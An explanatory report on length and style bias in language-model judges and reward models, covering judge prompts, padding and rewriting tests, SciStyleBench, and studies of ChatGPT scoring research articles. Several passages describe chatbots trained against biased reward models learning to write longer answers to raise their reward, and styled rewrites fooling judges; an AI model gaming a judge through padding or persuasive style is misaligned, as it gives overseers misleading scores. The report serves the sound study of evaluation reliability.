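# Length bias in model-based evaluation: whether AI judges reward longer and more complicated proposals regardless of merit

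## What a model judge does and what length bias means

A model judge is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two texts. Developers use model judges to compare chatbots, provide the reward signal for training other models, and decide which machine-written research proposals to test. Length bias is a suspected fault in which a judge gives a text a higher score because it is long, whether or not the extra words improve it. Judges may also overrate proposals with many parts or heavy mathematics, which can look better on paper than they perform in experiments. Researchers have tested for both effects but disagree about how large they are and which tests can detect them.

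### The judging procedure

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines how a model judge works. The user combines the text being judged with a context, usually a prompt template that contains criteria. The language model generates a continuation, and the user reads the evaluation from it. The evaluation may be a score (1 to 5, 1 to 10, or 0 to 100), a yes or no, or a choice between two or more texts.

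*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) published an early set of judge prompts in full. For a pairwise choice, the judge receives a question, two answers and six criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must write a short explanation and then output A, B or a tie. The prompt also tells the judge not to let the length of the answers influence its verdict. This instruction is hard to follow, since answers with more depth and detail are usually longer. The companion prompt for scoring a single answer from 1 to 10 has the same six criteria but no instruction about length.

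The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so ranking 100 proposals by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, while scoring each proposal separately takes 100 judgments. Scores, however, can miss small differences between two texts, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Gu and colleagues report that model judges also agree better with humans when both compare texts in pairs. Some pairwise prompts require the judge to choose one text, while others allow a tie or separate ties into "both good" and "both bad".

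Pairwise judges are also sensitive to the order of the texts. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4, the most consistent judge they tested, kept its verdict 65% of the time. Newer models do better. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same check on research proposals with eleven judges, and ten of them kept their overall verdict in 70.6% to 92.5% of cases. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and to treat a verdict that flips as a tie. A stricter version, the order-swap rule, counts a verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders.

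### Judges as a filter for research ideas

Most of this report concerns judges that read proposals before anyone has run an experiment. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) explain that these judges are in demand because language models now produce ideas quickly and cheaply, while training runs remain slow and many ideas don't help. Human labour is scarcer still. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, which took 103 hours on average. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, describes model judges as a middle option between automatic metrics, which often miss the concept, and experiments or human review, which are too expensive to apply to everything.

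*SciDER* (2026) describes a working filter of this kind. The system drafts a pool of ideas from the literature, and judges rank them in batches by novelty, feasibility, impact and specificity. Its designers preferred rankings because absolute scores drift from run to run. The system turns the ranks into a weighted score, revises and combines the better ideas, and repeats the cycle until it reaches a fixed number of model calls. If the judges favoured length, each round would pass longer proposals on to the next.

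A coding agent can check its work against a test score, but ideation has no such score, as *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) points out. Developers therefore often rely on a judge's ratings of novelty and quality. Errors in those ratings are hard to notice because a proposal that the judge wrongly rejects never gets the experiment that would have exposed the mistake.

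### Three kinds of ground truth

Merit here means whatever the judge is supposed to measure. To check whether a judge measures it, researchers need a separate record of which text is better. They have used human preferences, reviewers' scores and measured outcomes.

Human preference is the easiest evidence of a proposal's merit to collect. Chen and colleagues gathered more than 6,000 blind comparisons of machine-written proposals from 105 computer scientists. For each pair, the scientists said which idea they would rather put time and resources into and compared the two on novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity. These votes show what informed readers want from a proposal, but not whether the method would work. The readers also often disagree: experts who saw the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, with ties counting as half votes.

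Reviewers' scores come with a rubric and usually more time per item, but when a proposal has not been carried out, part of its score is a forecast. Si and colleagues checked such forecasts. Before execution, reviewers gave 24 ideas written by a language model an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness. After researchers carried out the ideas, reviewers who read the resulting papers and code gave them 4.1. The score for 19 ideas by human experts stayed at 4.8. Reviewers had therefore overrated the model's ideas but not the experts', which nobody could have learned from the original scores.

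A measured outcome is the result of trying the idea. Bansal and colleagues built a set of 288 machine-learning ideas, each with the change in test score it produced. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers and recorded which had won on more benchmarks. These outcomes do not depend on anyone's taste for long or elegant proposals, so they are the best available check on whether a judge picks ideas that work.

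Benchmark results have limits too, since each applies to one dataset and one implementation. Bansal and colleagues had two different models implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 of the ideas, the two implementations scored within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, so the implementation mattered less than one might fear. But many ideas in their main set changed the score by less than that, and whether such an idea appears to help or hurt may depend on how the data happened to be split. Two such ideas are close to an outcome tie, meaning that neither is really better. A benchmark gain also doesn't show whether the idea is new or the problem is worth solving.

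*HindSight* (2026) compares generated ideas with papers that appeared later, as a proxy for merit. Ideas that a model judge rated as more novel were less likely to match later work (rank correlation −0.29), and those it rated as more feasible were more likely to (+0.25). This method measures what the field went on to pursue, which is related to merit but can miss a good idea that nobody took up.

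The choice among these standards also determines what counts as bias. A detailed experimental plan makes a proposal longer, and an expert choosing a project to work on for a year has good reason to want one, but the plan doesn't make the underlying method more effective. A judge that prefers the longer proposal can therefore be right if the standard is expert judgment and wrong if the standard is how well the method works.

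### Length, verbosity and complexity

Length is the number of words or characters. Verbosity is the part of that length that adds no content. Complexity is the number of parts, steps or equations in the proposal itself, however many words the description takes. Here are three versions of an invented research idea for a system that should decline to answer when it is unsure.

The system asks the model each question five times. If at least four of the five answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

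> Padded: We propose a simple but principled procedure. For each question, we put that same question to the model five separate times, which gives five answers. We then compare these five answers with one another. If at least four of the five are in agreement, we return the answer on which they agree. If fewer than four agree, we return no answer and reply "I don't know" instead.

In the proposal with more components, the model answers each question five times. A second model checks each answer against a retrieved document and scores it from 0 to 1. The system multiplies that score by the first model's stated confidence and adds up the products for answers that agree. It returns the answer with the highest total if that total exceeds a threshold tuned on 500 held-out questions, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

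The plain version has 23 words, the padded version has 67, and the version with more components has 65. Implementing the plain and padded versions would produce the same program, so if merit means how well the idea works, a judge that scores the padded text higher has made a mistake. The version with more components is a different idea. Its document check might catch errors that five agreeing answers share, or its second model might introduce errors of its own. Only an experiment would show whether it works better, so a judge that prefers it may be right.

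*Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of automatic metrics for translation quality, also distinguishes adding correct content from varying the wording while the content stays fixed. Many discussions of length bias conflate the two.

### Bias as an effect at fixed merit

Length bias is the effect of length on a judge's verdict when merit stays the same. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put the idea in causal terms. They study reward models, which are models trained to score answers, and define the effect of an attribute as the average of

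score(text with the attribute) − score(same text without it)

where the two texts are alike in every other respect. If the attribute is length, an unbiased judge has an average difference of zero. The effect can also be negative. *BiasScope* (2026) accordingly defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter text that disregards quality.

Under this definition, knowing that a judge picks the longer text 60% of the time establishes very little. Suppose the longer text is better in 60 of a test set's 100 pairs. A judge that gets every pair right picks the longer text 60 times. A judge that ignores the content and picks the longer text with 60% probability also does so about 60 times, but is right in only about 52 pairs. We can't distinguish the two judges by this rate alone. A rate of 50% doesn't show that a judge is unbiased either, since on this test set it would mean the judge had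 rejected some longer texts that were better.

The missing number is the base rate, the share of pairs with clearly different lengths in which the longer text is better. Chen and colleagues provide something close to it for research proposals. They counted how often the experts and the model judges chose the longer proposal in pairs from systems of similar strength.

| Criterion | Experts chose the longer | Judges chose the longer |
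|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Novelty | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| Feasibility | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Significance | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 58.1% |

The judges chose the longer proposal at almost the same rate for novelty and specificity. Compared with the experts, they chose it six points more often for novelty, slightly less often for specificity, and more than five points less often for feasibility. These differences are only suggestive, because the experts may also have a length bias, and a judge with the same bias would appear unbiased in this table.

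### Two basic tests

One way to hold merit fixed is to change a text's length without changing its substance and see whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase every item, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals, so that a list of five became a list of ten with no new content. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, apply the method to 600 research ideas. They treat each idea as substance plus style, and produce some versions that change only the style, such as a verbose one, and others that add or remove substance.

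Rewriting a text to make it longer can also change its substance. When human annotators checked 40 of the verbose versions, they found that 37 had kept the original substance. Rewriting models also make changes that nobody requested, such as correcting typos. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each text to change its length, rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Incidental changes appear in both and tend to cancel out. A judge that gives every text the same score would pass this test perfectly, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses truncated answers as well as padded ones. A good judge should not reward the filler and should detect when part of an answer is missing.

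The other test leaves the texts as they are and sorts the pairs by their labels. In a longer-wins pair the longer text is the better one, and in a shorter-wins pair the shorter text is. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, who study judges of answers about images, measure length bias as

length gap = accuracy on longer-wins pairs − accuracy on shorter-wins pairs

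A judge that is right in 80% of pairs where the longer response is better and 60% of pairs where the shorter one is better has a length gap of 20 percentage points. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) assembles pairs of both types, labelled by which response is correct. In its hardest cases, the right answer is a single line and the wrong one is a long, well-organised chain of reasoning. Wen and colleagues similarly split their pairs of research ideas by length.

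This test can use proposals as people and models actually write them, but the two texts in a pair then differ in much besides length. If the pairs in which the shorter text wins are harder to judge for some other reason, a judge with no length bias will still show a gap. How test sets handle ties can also change the size of the gap.

Researchers have drawn four conclusions from these results. One is that judges reward length itself, so padding alone can raise a score. Another is that longer texts score higher mostly because they contain more. A third is that the bias was real in older judges but is now small, or varies so much from judge to judge that no general claim holds. The last is that a judge can lean towards complicated proposals and still reject the ones that do not work.

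## The view that judges reward length itself

Most of the evidence that judges reward length itself comes from chatbot answers, which researchers have tested far more than research proposals. The evidence is strong for some judges and some kinds of padding, but several well-known results show only that length correlates with high scores.

### The tests of 2023

Zheng and colleagues took early measurements with a repetitive-list test, which doubles a numbered list by putting a rephrased copy in front of it. They tested 23 answers and counted a failure whenever the judge preferred the doubled list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). All three judges called a tie when shown two identical answers, so they weren't picking a winner every time.

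The test holds content fixed about as well as any, but such blunt repetition is easy to spot. GPT-4's low failure rate shows that it could detect when an answer made the same points twice, but not that it would avoid rewarding padding spread through ordinary prose.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had one small model write 100 answers to each of three writing prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers in both orders. When the lengths differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The researchers acknowledge that the longer answers may have been better, so they then used a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two conversations.

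GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually agreed with these people's choice when it was the longer conversation, but much less often when it was the shorter one. The difference in agreement was 43 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 33 for GPT-4.

Those gaps are large, but they probably overstate the bias. Only one person labeled each pair, and people in this dataset also tended to choose the longer conversation. If longer conversations are usually more helpful, the pairs where the person chose the shorter one will include more close calls and more labeling mistakes, which would produce a gap even without bias. Newer models have also replaced all the judges in both studies, so the figures describe the problem in 2023, not its current size.

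### Longer answers with the same content

Later tests spread the padding through the answer. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, took 200 answers, most of them to questions about images, and added redundant sentences by hand, because a model rewriting the answers might also have improved them. Each judge saw the original and the padded version in both orders. Some of the five judges strongly favoured the padded answers, and as a group they were less robust to padding than to a change of order. Lee and colleagues score a judge by how often it chooses the concise original. A judge unaffected by length but forced to choose would score about 50%, so only a score well below that is evidence of length bias.

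In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had models and people judge the same pairs of rewritten answers. They took 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers, and had a language model produce a plain and a wordy answer to each. They used the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues to cancel out incidental changes. The judges included four reward models and three general models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models chose the wordy version in 60.1% of pairs. The general models differed most from the human majority on length and vagueness, two of the five features studied.

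The 60.1% rate shows a modest preference, well below the 89.5% for answers that the researchers had turned into lists. Part of that preference may be for information rather than length. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the plain answer says in ten words that exercise helps the heart, the muscles and stress. The wordy answer is clumsy and takes 41 words, but readers learn more from it because it also suggests jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions resistance training.

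*BiasScope* reports the largest effect. The study used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is labeled "better", and had a large model lengthen only the worse answer. It then cut the lengthened answers back to roughly their original length and reran the judges.

| Judge | Worse answer | Average tokens | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | 183 | 24.9% |
| Llama | Lengthened | 375 | 58.5% |
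| Llama | Lengthened, then cut | 175 | 24.6% |
| Mistral | Original | 210 | 34.7% |
| Mistral | Lengthened | 426 | 65.7% |
| Mistral | Lengthened, then cut | 199 | 29.9% |

Both judges went from mostly right to mostly wrong when the worse answer doubled in length, and the effect disappeared when the extra text was cut. This suggests that length was the cause, but the rewriting model may also have improved weak answers while lengthening them. RewardBench includes open-ended chat as well as questions with a correct answer, and in open-ended chat a fuller answer can deserve to win. Cutting the text would then remove the improvement along with the length. It would also leave an answer that stops partway, which a good judge should mark down.

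The designers checked whether their rewrites turned wrong answers into right ones, but on a different test set and with rewrites that targeted other biases. The share of pairs in which both answers reached the same result rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%. Their rewrites are therefore unlikely to correct mistakes often, but they could still make smaller improvements in open-ended answers.

*BiasScope* also shows that a rewrite can mislead a judge while adding hardly any words. Its harder test set contains 1,178 pairs in which the rewritten wrong answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, the most robust of the five judges, 20.4% of the time. These rates are higher than a judge would show on ordinary pairs, because the test set includes only pairs that had fooled another model whichever answer came first. Still, a judge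 that chooses these wrong answers is responding to something other than their length.

Shortening answers is another way to test whether judges prefer longer ones. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a model judge compares a system's answers with those of a fixed baseline. They made one kind of change to all of a strong system's answers and measured how much of its score the system lost.

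| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A system that started with a score of 40 would drop to about 15 if its answers were compressed, but only to about 35 if each answer contained a serious error. The researchers told the rewriting model, GPT-4o mini, not to change or remove any factual claims, so the compressed answers should have been as informative as the originals.

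Two things weaken this comparison as evidence against the judge. An answer compressed as far as possible loses explanation and readability even if every claim survives, and many human readers would mark it down too. A judge that doesn't know the subject can also miss a single altered fact, and the judge here was again GPT-4o mini, a small model. The low penalty for errors may therefore be due as much to the judge missing them as to it giving them little weight. The experiment does show that a developer who wanted a higher score from this judge would gain more by avoiding brevity than by checking facts.

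### Longer answers in ordinary comparisons

Other studies use unaltered answers and count how often the longer one wins. In *REPA*, Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,000 Russian queries with two answers each, and had eight models judge the pairs on ten types of error and on overall quality. The longer answer won between 26% and 57% of the time, depending on the judge and the criterion. It won more than half the time in only 16 of the 88 combinations of judge and criterion, and 11 of those came from one judge, GigaChat Lite.

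The judges could also call both answers good or both bad, so a judge that chose the longer answer 35% of the time may have chosen the shorter one even less often. The rates therefore don't show that most of the judges preferred shorter answers, or how often the longer answer deserved to win. The most suspicious figure is GigaChat Lite's 56.8% on relevance, its highest rate of choosing the longer answer on any criterion. Relevance required the judge to pick the answer with less redundant information, and longer answers have more room for redundancy.

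*AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, comes closer to holding merit fixed without rewriting anything, by looking at pairs of answers that differed in length but that people had rated as ties. Every judge preferred the longer answer more often than chance would explain. Some of this preference may be legitimate, since two answers can tie for a human rater and still differ slightly in content. The practical effect was small. Ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the ranking of systems hardly changed because no system benefited much more than the others.

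Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to rate answers on five criteria and give an overall verdict, then compared the ratings across systems. The overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness and only 0.11 with conciseness, even though conciseness was one of the criteria in the prompt. Each judge gave its overall verdict and its style rating in the same response, so it may have rated an answer as stylish because it already preferred that answer. The near-perfect correlation therefore doesn't prove that judges care about style above all, though people often read it that way. The low figure for conciseness is harder to explain like this, since a judge that rated its favourites highly on everything would have called them concise too.

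### How judges may learn to prefer length

The usual explanation starts with the data that developers use to train chatbots. People compare two answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. In the standard method the model gives each answer a score R and predicts

probability that answer 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Training raises the reward model's scores for preferred answers and lowers its scores for rejected ones, without using any information about why an answer was preferred. If preferred answers are somewhat longer on average, the reward model can improve its predictions by giving longer answers higher scores, and it will readily do so if length is easier to detect than accuracy or relevance. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so the chatbot learns to write longer answers.

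Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) followed this chain on three datasets. They measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one, how strongly a reward model's scores rose with length, and how much longer a chatbot's answers became after training. They also grouped answers of similar length to see how much of the reward gain remained within each group.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
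|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes | Automatic labels |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In the WebGPT column, human raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely, and almost all of the chatbot's improvement came from writing more. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason in the training process. The reward models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly even odds and learned mainly from a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer was usually preferred. Most of the models' confident errors favored the longer answer.

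Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Chatbots trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD, against 58%, 58% and 63% with the learned reward. A further check suggests that the judges, which were also models, were not simply rewarding length. The longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained chatbot, but won only 48% of the time. Training for length had apparently changed the answers in some other way that the judges favored, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

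Singhal and colleagues removed the imbalance in the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common at each size of length difference. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. Imbalance in the labels therefore accounts for the bias on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but for hardly any of it on RLCD. These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the exact figures are not reliable estimates for current systems.

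Bharadwaj and colleagues found similar amplification in newer reward models, though their summary figures cover all five features they studied, not just length. On average, people slightly disliked answers altered to add a feature (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature's presence and their choices), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time, and the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time. People can like a feature in ordinary answers, where it often accompanies good content, and dislike it when a rewrite adds it for no reason. A reward model trained only on ordinary answers has little basis for telling the two cases apart.

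All this concerns reward models, but many judges are general chatbots working from a prompt. Saito and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have picked up its preference from similar human data, but they left the cause open. *BiasScope* offers more direct evidence from an experiment that trained two chatbots on a standard preference dataset and tested them as judges before and after. Mistral's error rate on RewardBench rose from 14.3% to 20.6%, and Llama's rose from 21.5% to 23.2%. *BiasScope* then repeated the training with the rejected answers rewritten to look more appealing, so that the attractive features now appeared in the answers the chatbots were trained to reject. This time the error rates were 13.3% and 20.3%, slightly below the original rates.

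Preference data can therefore make a prompted judge worse or better, although this experiment mixed many biases and didn't isolate length. *Judging the Judges* found that the direction of length bias differs between model families. This suggests that preference data isn't the whole explanation, since human raters everywhere tend to favour fuller answers, which should bias judges from different developers the same way.

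## Evidence that presentation sways judges of research ideas and papers

A judge can often check a chatbot's answer against facts it already knows, but it has little besides the text to judge an untested research idea by, so presentation could matter more. Rewriting experiments show that presentation changes the scores of ideas and papers. There is less evidence that judges of research reward length or complicated language. Much of that evidence is correlational, and some newer results suggest the opposite.

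### SciStyleBench: 600 ideas in 15 versions

Ji and colleagues released their rewritten research ideas in August 2026 as a benchmark called SciStyleBench. The 600 ideas come from papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine-learning conferences, and range from computer science to biology and economics. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reworded versions.

| Group | Versions | What changes |
|---|---|---|
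| Reference | Original, paraphrase, plain | Wording only; the plain version drops all rhetoric |
| Style | Verbose, grand narrative, overconfident, novelty emphasis, application framing | Presentation |
| Substance | Hollow, flawed, enriched | Support removed, logical weakness added, or information added |
| Mixed | Deceptive hollow, confident flaw, verbose enriched, "ultimate hype" | Several of the above at once |

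The invented idea from earlier was a system that asks a model the same question five times and declines to answer if the answers disagree. A hollow version might describe the system as a new foundation for trustworthy AI without explaining how it decides when to decline. A flawed version might present agreement among the five answers as proof that they are correct. The "confident flaw" version would state that mistake with great certainty.

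Judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity in three settings: with no literature, with titles and abstracts from a fixed pool of papers in the idea's field, and with 50 papers retrieved for that idea. Each setting had 9,000 texts. All versions of an idea came with the same papers in the same order, so differences in the literature can't explain differences between their scores.

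Ji and colleagues summarise each judge with three numbers. In the formulas, J(x) is the judge's score for text x. The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how far scores move when only the style changes:

SBI = average of |(J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))|

The average covers all ideas and all five criteria, and zero is the best result. The paraphrase is meant to remove the effect of rewriting itself. But J(plain) appears in both brackets and cancels, so the index is the average of |J(styled) − J(paraphrase)|, the typical gap in points between a styled version and an ordinary paraphrase.

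The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance gets the higher score:

SRR = (number of pairs with J(better) > J(worse)) / (number of pairs)

Its pairs are enriched versus plain, plain versus hollow, and plain versus flawed. The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) applies the same formula to harder pairs, in which a sound idea in plain language is paired with a weak idea in persuasive language. The best value for both rates is 1, and a tied score counts as a failure.

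### How the judges did

Without the style-detecting add-on that Ji and colleagues built, four general-purpose models averaged an SBI of 0.566, an SRR of 0.504 and an AWR of 0.554 across the three settings. They gave the better version a higher score only about half the time. This isn't necessarily as bad as guessing, because ties earn no credit. A judge that scored the better version higher in half the pairs and tied the rest would also get 0.5, without ever preferring the worse version.

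The averages conceal large differences between judges. These are the results without literature, including two models that their developers trained to review papers:

| Judge | SBI (lower is better) | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| OpenReviewer | 0.494 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
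| AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B | 0.478 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, almost never scored the better version higher. Without it, the general-purpose judges' averages in the three settings improve to 0.43, 0.62 and 0.70.

The style index is hard to interpret on its own because it doesn't adjust for how widely a judge spreads its scores. A judge that spreads them widely will react more strongly to everything, including style. Of the two Qwen models, the smaller one's scores shifted more than twice as much in response to style, yet it was much better at recognising substance.

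OpenReviewer has the opposite problem. When it received the fixed pool of literature, its SBI fell to 0.078, which looks almost perfect, but its SRR and AWR were both zero. It apparently gave nearly every text the same score, so its insensitivity to style is of no use.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had a milder version of the same problem. When it was given papers retrieved for each idea, its style index (SBI) improved from 0.487 to 0.202, but its SRR fell from 0.76 to 0.40 and its AWR from 0.75 to 0.42. SBI alone would therefore be a misleading measure of whether the papers made it a better judge.

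Ji and colleagues also ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each ranking with that of the plain versions. Membership of the top 5 changed by 4.6%, and membership of the top 30 by 15.9%, so a laboratory with the resources to test 30 ideas would test about five different ones. But every idea in a ranking had the same style, so a judge that added a point to every verbose text would leave the order unchanged. The figures therefore don't measure how much one author would gain by padding a single proposal.

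### What SciStyleBench says about length

SciStyleBench's headline figures are weaker evidence of length bias than they seem, because its index uses absolute values and so doesn't show whether verbosity raised or lowered scores. If a judge raises one verbose idea by a point and lowers another by a point, the index is 1 even though verbosity had no effect on average. A high index could even come from judges that favor shorter proposals. Judges did favor shorter proposals in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where longer ones won only 18.1% to 46.5% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

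Random variation in scores also raises the index. If a judge ignores style but its scores are randomly half a point too high or too low, two versions of the same idea would get equal scores half the time and differ by a point the other half, for an index of 0.5. The score gap between two plain paraphrases would be a fairer baseline.

Some of the sensitivity to style is also legitimate, because a clarity score should change when a text becomes wordy or grandiose. Clarity scores moved most (1.185), followed by feasibility (0.702). If the clarity figure covers the same judges and settings as the overall figure of 0.566, the other four criteria average about 0.41.

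The verbose versions don't isolate length either, because the benchmark defines them as expanding the description "with additional detail", which can make a proposal more specific. The annotators found the substance intact in 37 of 40 rewrites and the quality unchanged in 36, so most of the rewrites were sound, but a judge may have had a reason to prefer some of the others.

All six judges are open models, and five have 27 billion parameters or fewer. The results are good evidence that cheap judges, which a system ranking thousands of ideas might well use, give unstable scores when the wording changes, but they don't show how the strongest current models behave.

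### Abstract length and difficult language in 99,277 articles

Another approach is to leave the texts unchanged and test whether a model's scores correlate with style more strongly than experts' scores do. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) did this with 99,277 journal articles that departments had submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of research quality. Three ChatGPT models read each article's title and abstract and scored the article from 1 to 4 by the REF's criteria. Kousha and Thelwall averaged the models' scores, then computed rank correlations between features of the abstract and both the averaged scores and the experts' scores.

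They measured linguistic complexity mainly by the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. It describes how hard the text is to read, not how many parts the research has. These are the correlations in eight of the 34 fields:

| Field | Grade level and ChatGPT's score | Grade level and expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 0.353 | 0.069 |
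| Agriculture | 0.322 | 0.177 |
| Allied Health Professions | 0.285 | 0.071 |
| Psychology | 0.244 | 0.057 |
| Engineering | 0.215 | 0.073 |
| Chemistry | 0.212 | 0.083 |
| Public Health | 0.185 | 0.003 |
| Biological Sciences | 0.113 | 0.013 |

ChatGPT's scores rose with grade level by a statistically significant amount in 23 of the 34 fields. Expert scores did so in only nine and fell in six others, including Modern Languages and Linguistics (−0.163) and Philosophy (−0.112).

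The pattern for length is less uniform. ChatGPT's scores rose with abstract length in 22 fields, including History (0.218), Philosophy (0.214) and English Language and Literature (0.194), and fell in seven, most clearly in Clinical Medicine (−0.311) and Biological Sciences (−0.188). Expert scores rose with length in three fields and fell in 12. ChatGPT's scores thus favoured long abstracts more than the experts' scores did in many fields, but they did not favour them generally. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that some of the negative results may arise because medical journals often require structured abstracts and set strict word limits.

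### Why these correlations don't show cause

The study can't show that longer or harder abstracts cause higher scores, because the articles differ in more than style. A trial that uses advanced statistics may need longer words than a simple survey, and it may also be better research. Kousha and Thelwall correlated one feature at a time with scores and didn't adjust for topic or method within a field.

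The comparison with experts was meant to deal with this problem, because if difficult language merely accompanied better research, expert scores should rise with it too. But the REF had destroyed its scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article the average score of its department. Averaging removes most of the differences in score between articles, which weakens any correlation with style. The later journal version, *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), acknowledges that averaging may explain some of the gap between ChatGPT and the experts.

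Thelwall's estimates of individual quality scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life-science fields allow one partial check. In Clinical Medicine, grade level had a correlation of 0.329 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.124 with these individual scores. The gap of 0.21 is smaller than the 0.28 in the full dataset, but still substantial. However, the individual scores are one reader's estimates, not the verdicts of REF panels.

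In an earlier study, *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2025) had GPT-4o mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields. After they adjusted for publication year and the first author's country, longer titles and abstracts went with higher scores in every field, significantly so in 23. The association was much weaker once they also adjusted for the journal's average citation rate. Better-cited journals tend to publish longer abstracts, and their articles tend to score higher. They conclude that most of the association comes from this difference between journals and that a small bias towards longer abstracts remains.

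Medicine was among the fields where they found the strongest positive correlations with length, and the average correlation was 0.195 even within medical journals. Among the REF articles, however, Clinical Medicine had the strongest negative correlation reported. A simple preference for long abstracts would produce positive correlations in both collections of medical papers. Length probably reflects different things in each, such as the type of article or the journal's required format.

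Evidence from conference papers is also mixed. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) compared four models with human reviewers on 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. After adjusting for author characteristics, research area and the human rating predicted from the paper's full text, they compared the top and bottom thirds of papers on each feature to see where models rated papers higher than humans did on a 10-point scale.

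All four models scored papers with long main texts slightly less generously, by 0.06 to 0.16 points, though the difference was significant for only two models. Papers dense with formulas also got less generous scores, by 0.10 to 0.29 points, the opposite of what one would expect if mathematics impressed the models. The length of the abstract made almost no difference. Papers with long titles, however, got scores that were 0.74 to 0.91 points more generous. A few extra words in a title seem unlikely to raise a score that much, so the adjustments may have missed real differences between the papers, in which case the smaller figures are uncertain too.

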